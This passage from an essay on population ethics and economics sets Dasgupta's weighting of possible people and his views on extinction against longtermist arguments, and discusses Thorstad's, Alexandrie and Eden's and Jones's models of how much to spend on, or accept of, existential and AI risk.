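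However, the present generation does not control the whole future. Dasgupta thinks it should choose only the size of the next generation and leave later choices to later people, each of whom will count themselves fully and their own possible children at μ. He treats the result as the equilibrium of a game between generations. Maskin agrees but points out that people's choices now will change what their successors choose, and that the present generation should take this into account. This point is clearly strong in the case of preventing extinction, since there can be no later choices without successors.

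### Permission and value

Scheffler's prerogative permits a person to bring about a worse outcome when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from her, but it does not make the worse outcome any better. Cowen and Parfit raised this kind of objection to discounting, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead has made a similar point in defence of longtermism. People may be entitled to favour themselves and their children, but that does not make the wellbeing of strangers in the distant future worth less. Greaves and MacAskill also separate the claim that far-future effects matter most for the value of an option from the claim that they matter most for what people ought to do. If Dasgupta's weight rests on a prerogative, it bears on only the second claim.

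Dasgupta can answer that he wanted a theory for people who have to decide, and never set out to say which population is best from no particular point of view. This answer is consistent, but it greatly narrows his disagreement with longtermists. He would then not disagree with a longtermist who says only that extinction would be an immense loss of value.

Someone who is permitted to count possible people at a twentieth of the weight of living people must still act when the benefit to possible people is more than twenty times the loss to the living. Dasgupta and Beard defend a low weight but don't claim that 0.05 is the only correct figure. They think ethical analysis cannot yet fix the weight, μ, which they say reflects a culture's beliefs about individuals and time. They suggest it may be much closer to 1 in more communitarian societies.

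Mogensen offers another way to favour people close to the present. A parent may care more about her own child than about a stranger, and he argues that everyone now alive collectively stands in a similar relation to the next generation. Later generations are more distant relatives, so the living may have less reason to care about them. Beard and Kaczmarek quote his qualification that what ultimately matters is distance "in the family tree", not distance in time. Unlike a fixed μ, the weight he gives people would fall from one generation to the next, and it would apply to people who are certain to exist as well as to those who might not. His view is therefore potentially the greater threat to longtermism, but Greaves and MacAskill doubt that such partiality could defeat it, and they cite Mogensen himself.

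Beard and Kaczmarek go further and defend a positive pure time preference. They argue that time affects people's relations with one another, not the worth of their wellbeing, much as a parent has special reason to care for their child even though the child's wellbeing is worth no more than anyone else's. They also argue that later people will probably be better off, that future people's existence depends on present choices, and that causes work in only one direction.

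They illustrate the last point with a mining accident. Miners are trapped in two shafts, and rescuers can pass through a tunnel from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Only people already in A can help the injured there, while people from either shaft can help the injured in B. Beard and Kaczmarek think a rescuer in A should therefore care more about those in A, so that everyone receives a fair share of help. Similarly, only people alive now can help the present generation, while both present and future people can help future generations.

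This has some appeal as a reason to leave future poverty to future people, who may be richer. But it supports acting now to prevent extinction. If humanity dies out this century, nobody will be alive in the next to put it right, so the people who might have lived then depend entirely on those alive today. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that a preference for present wellbeing probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

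## Human extinction and the priority of AI risk

Dasgupta also wants people to take the risk of extinction seriously, but his reasons differ from those of longtermists. In *On Natural Capital*, which Literary Hub excerpted in 2026, he writes that carbon emissions and biodiversity loss have made it possible for humanity to cause its own extinction. People mostly accept that they will die, but he thinks they have no settled way of talking about human extinction. They can see that the loss would include all the future lives that extinction would prevent, but they do not agree on how to value it.

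### Responsibility and descendants

Natural disasters like the one that caused the fifth mass extinction 66 million years ago are bound to happen over a long enough period, and nobody is to blame for them. Dasgupta argues that the risks people create have "greater moral gravity" than risks they cannot control. He says that even a billion tons of carbon makes extinction very slightly more likely.

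Dasgupta conflates causing a risk with being able to control it. Nobody causes asteroids, but the deflection system in Greaves and MacAskill's example would give people some control over them. If moral gravity depends on control, failing to build the system could be as serious as emitting carbon. A total utilitarian would consider only how likely each disaster is and how much wellbeing it would destroy.

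Dasgupta's examples are climate change and biodiversity loss, and he appears to have made no public statement on extinction risk from AI. His principle would still cover that risk, because people would have built the systems that caused the harm.

Dasgupta finds it "cold and impersonal" to judge extinction only by the wellbeing of people who would then never exist. He prefers an argument from Jonathan Schell, whose book *The Fate of the Earth* considered what a nuclear war might destroy. Schell called the loss of all future generations a second death, on top of the deaths of everyone alive. He thought part of that loss would fall on the living. An artist, for example, assumes that later people will see the work, which loses much of its point without them.

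Most people do not produce lasting art or science, so Dasgupta extends the argument to families. Parents pass on stories, rituals and values, which their children carry on after the parents die. "Our descendants are not us," he writes, "but they are not outside us either." He therefore rejects the complaint, which he finds in Alexander Herzen and Immanuel Kant, that later generations benefit from earlier ones and give nothing back.

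This reason for preventing extinction fits well with Generation-Relative Utilitarianism, because the loss falls on living people, who count fully. But the artist loses about as much whether humanity would otherwise have lasted ten thousand years or a billion, so the argument gives little support to the enormous values that longtermists put on survival, a limit Dasgupta does not discuss. A defender of the argument must also explain what living people lose if extinction comes without warning, before anyone learns that their work will not last. Perhaps a project's failure can harm someone who never learns of it, but that is a further claim about what makes a life go well.

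### How likely each danger is

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following hundred years at about one in ten. He put the chance at about one in a thousand each for climate change and other environmental damage, and at one in ten thousand for all natural risks together. By these estimates, AI is 50 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as the two environmental risks combined.

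More recently, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used a 1% risk from AI over roughly the next decade as his main case, a figure he considers fairly conservative. He cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. All these figures are judgements with no track record. Ord's also include disasters that humanity would survive but that would permanently ruin its prospects. Still, even Jones's 1% is five times Ord's combined figure for the environment, and it covers a much shorter period.

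### Extinction risk as a discount rate

The value of reducing these risks depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari worked out how to allow for a constant chance of extinction. If that chance is h each year, the chance of surviving for t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ

which is almost the same as the discount factor 1/(1 + h)ᵗ. Society can therefore plan as if it will last forever, provided it discounts future wellbeing at the rate h. Dasgupta and Heal applied this in 1979 to a thought experiment by the economist John Harsanyi, in which someone chooses a policy without knowing which generation they will belong to. With a constant extinction risk, that person would maximize the sum W with δ equal to h.

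At Stern's estimate of extinction risk, 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years. Removing one year's risk gives a 0.1% chance of saving those 1,000 years, which is worth one year of human wellbeing. If the risk were 1% a year, the expected future would be only 100 years, and removing one year's risk would still be worth one year.

For a population of eight billion, a year of wellbeing is equivalent to 100 million lives of 80 years. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 100 trillion future people, removing a 0.1% risk of extinction would be worth 100 billion lives, a thousand times more. The difference comes entirely from what happens to the risk in later years. Yaari's method also treats the hazard rate as fixed, which is reasonable when a government is choosing how much to save, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction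 is choosing that rate.

### Thorstad's challenge

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) develops the same point into an objection to many longtermists, who often say that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He argues that the first claim tends to undermine the second.

He begins with a model from Ord in which every century has the same value and the same risk. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century at the 20% level.

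Reducing the risk is much more valuable if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% a century for a while and then falls.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
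| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. If the present is dangerous because of new technology, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large drop. He also considers a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. In that model, the danger comes from consumption, which suits climate change better than AI or engineered diseases. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but for a long time it would do little to protect them from a hostile AI system.

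Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Humanity may face the danger of building systems more capable than people only once, and if it survives, those systems might help it control other risks. A longtermist need not be confident of this. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the top right-hand cell of the table and a 90% chance to a permanent risk of 20%. The expected value of the cut is then about 16 centuries, or 160 times what it would be if the risk never fell. Thorstad's argument therefore works only against people who think a lasting fall in risk is very unlikely, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that probability.

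Thorstad cites Dasgupta's 2008 paper, but only as an example of discounting climate damage. In that paper, Dasgupta calls the assumption of a constant hazard rate "surely very questionable". He mentions a hazard rate that rises without limit as an alternative, but admits that economists have little idea how to model one in a scientifically reasonable way. If the rate rose, removing this year's risk would be worth less than a year of wellbeing, so his doubt about the constant rate does not by itself help longtermists.

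### Disasters that leave survivors

Longtermists usually rank extinction far above other disasters because they expect survivors to rebuild. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question that expectation in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They accept a zero δ, citing Dasgupta's 2008 paper as a survey of the arguments, and assume that every good life adds equally to social value.

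Alexandrie and Eden score a disaster by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost by the percentage of people it would kill now. Extinction scores 1, because both figures are 100%. A disaster that killed 10% of people but reduced the long-run total of lives by only 2% would score 0.2. The score depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, so Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of that choice.

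In the first model, social norms determine family size. If half the population dies, the population stays half as large as it would have been, and the disaster scores 1. In the second, the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh children against consumption. Having fewer workers raises wages, which makes children easier to afford but also increases the income parents lose by taking time away from work. The long-run loss can then be proportionally larger than the original one. Only the third, Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population, clearly predicts a recovery.

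In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie explains that even that recovery fails if the disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion as people, buildings and machines. Each survivor then has the same resources as before and no new reason to have more children. Severe environmental damage, as in Dasgupta's examples, would also destroy part of what people need to recover. A comparison based only on the chance of extinction would leave out this loss.

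Alexandrie and Eden's result doesn't show that AI risk gets too much attention. The score is a guide to spending only if governments already spend so that an extra pound would save as many current lives whichever danger it went to. That seems unlikely for a danger as new as AI. They also warn that their estimates rely on today's fertility patterns lasting far into the future. Dasgupta, who gives possible people less weight and favours a smaller population, would not treat a permanent fall in the number of people as a proportional loss.

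### When the model has no answer

Dasgupta has a more basic worry about using formal models for catastrophes. In his saving model, the return on wealth can vary at random from year to year. Write σ for the standard deviation of ln(1 + r), which measures how much it varies. His Proposition 4 says that no best policy exists if η is above 1 and

σ²/2 ≥ ln(1 + δ)/[η(η − 1)] + ln(1 + r)/η

where r is now the average return. With r at 4% and δ at 0.1%, the limit is a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points a year at η = 2, and 16 or 17 at η = 3. Dasgupta describes variation of this size as large, "but perhaps not remarkably so".

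The problem arises because, when η is above 1, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, as in the earlier function b − 1/c. Saving protects people against a long run of bad luck, so a higher saving rate always looks better. But at a saving rate of 100% nobody ever consumes anything. Dasgupta says that, crudely, every policy has an infinitely awful result. That result comes from outcomes in which people survive in extreme poverty, which this function ranks far below extinction.

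He considers solving the problem by excluding the very worst outcomes, putting a floor under wellbeing, choosing a final date or letting the extinction hazard rise, but he finds none of these fully satisfactory. Lowering η towards 1 would also remove the problem, but it would lead to the absurd saving rates he has already rejected.

Dasgupta thinks precaution can be reasonable without support from a formal model. The climate may pass irreversible tipping points, and past records offer little evidence of what would follow. Someone may reasonably believe that humanity should spend far more on climate change than the 2% of rich countries' GDP that Stern proposed, "even while being unable to justify it from formal modelling".

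People worried about AI could argue the same way, since they have even less experience to draw on. But this kind of argument cannot settle whether the next billion pounds should go to AI safety or to protecting forests. That is hard to decide without at least rough estimates of probabilities and effects.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones's models use such estimates, and their results can depend heavily on η. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks when faster growth from AI is worth a risk of extinction. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year that society uses it. At η = 1, society should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if it survives. At η = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%, and at η = 3, after less than two and a half years, with a total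 risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI at all, even at η = 1.

At η = 2, Jones uses the utility function b − 1/c, which makes a year of life worth bc − 1 times a year's consumption. He estimates from what Americans pay for safety that this value is six today, so b is 7 if today's American consumption is set to 1. Society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the ratio of the extra growth to the risk. This happens when consumption is 1.57 times today's level. The same function implies that a life on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, is not worth living. That is hard to accept for the world as a whole, and the threshold is nearly four times the neutral level that Dasgupta and Beard assume.

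In a second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk that society should accept. In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| η | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

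At the values of η that Dasgupta recommends, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because wellbeing is already fairly close to its ceiling. The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, so it justifies a much larger risk. The researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10% are above the risks that growth alone would justify at η = 2, but well below the risk that would be justified if AI also halved the death rate.

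The weight given to future generations makes no difference in the first model, because it scales the gains and losses equally. In the second, it can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and η at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, since more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation, and he counts all the additional people as a gain in his total utilitarian calculation. The 91% figure also depends on the assumption that the choice is between adopting AI now and never having its medical benefits. Jones notes that waiting may be better while people can still make AI safer.

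In his 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. In his main case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If Jones counts one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%.

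These results depend on how much spending reduces the risk. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, and still no weight on future people, recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third, because the risk is very small or spending hardly reduces it.

Jones keeps η at 2 throughout this paper. Solving his equation with the same value of life gives about 18% of GDP at η = 1 and 14% at η = 3. η matters much less here than in the earlier paper because Jones takes the value of life directly from policy, so η affects only how painful giving up consumption is. Neither paper cites Dasgupta.

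Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley likewise argue, in *Essays on Longtermism*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They think democratic governments cannot base such policy on the longtermist argument, because it would also require extreme sacrifices from the present generation to reduce existential risk.
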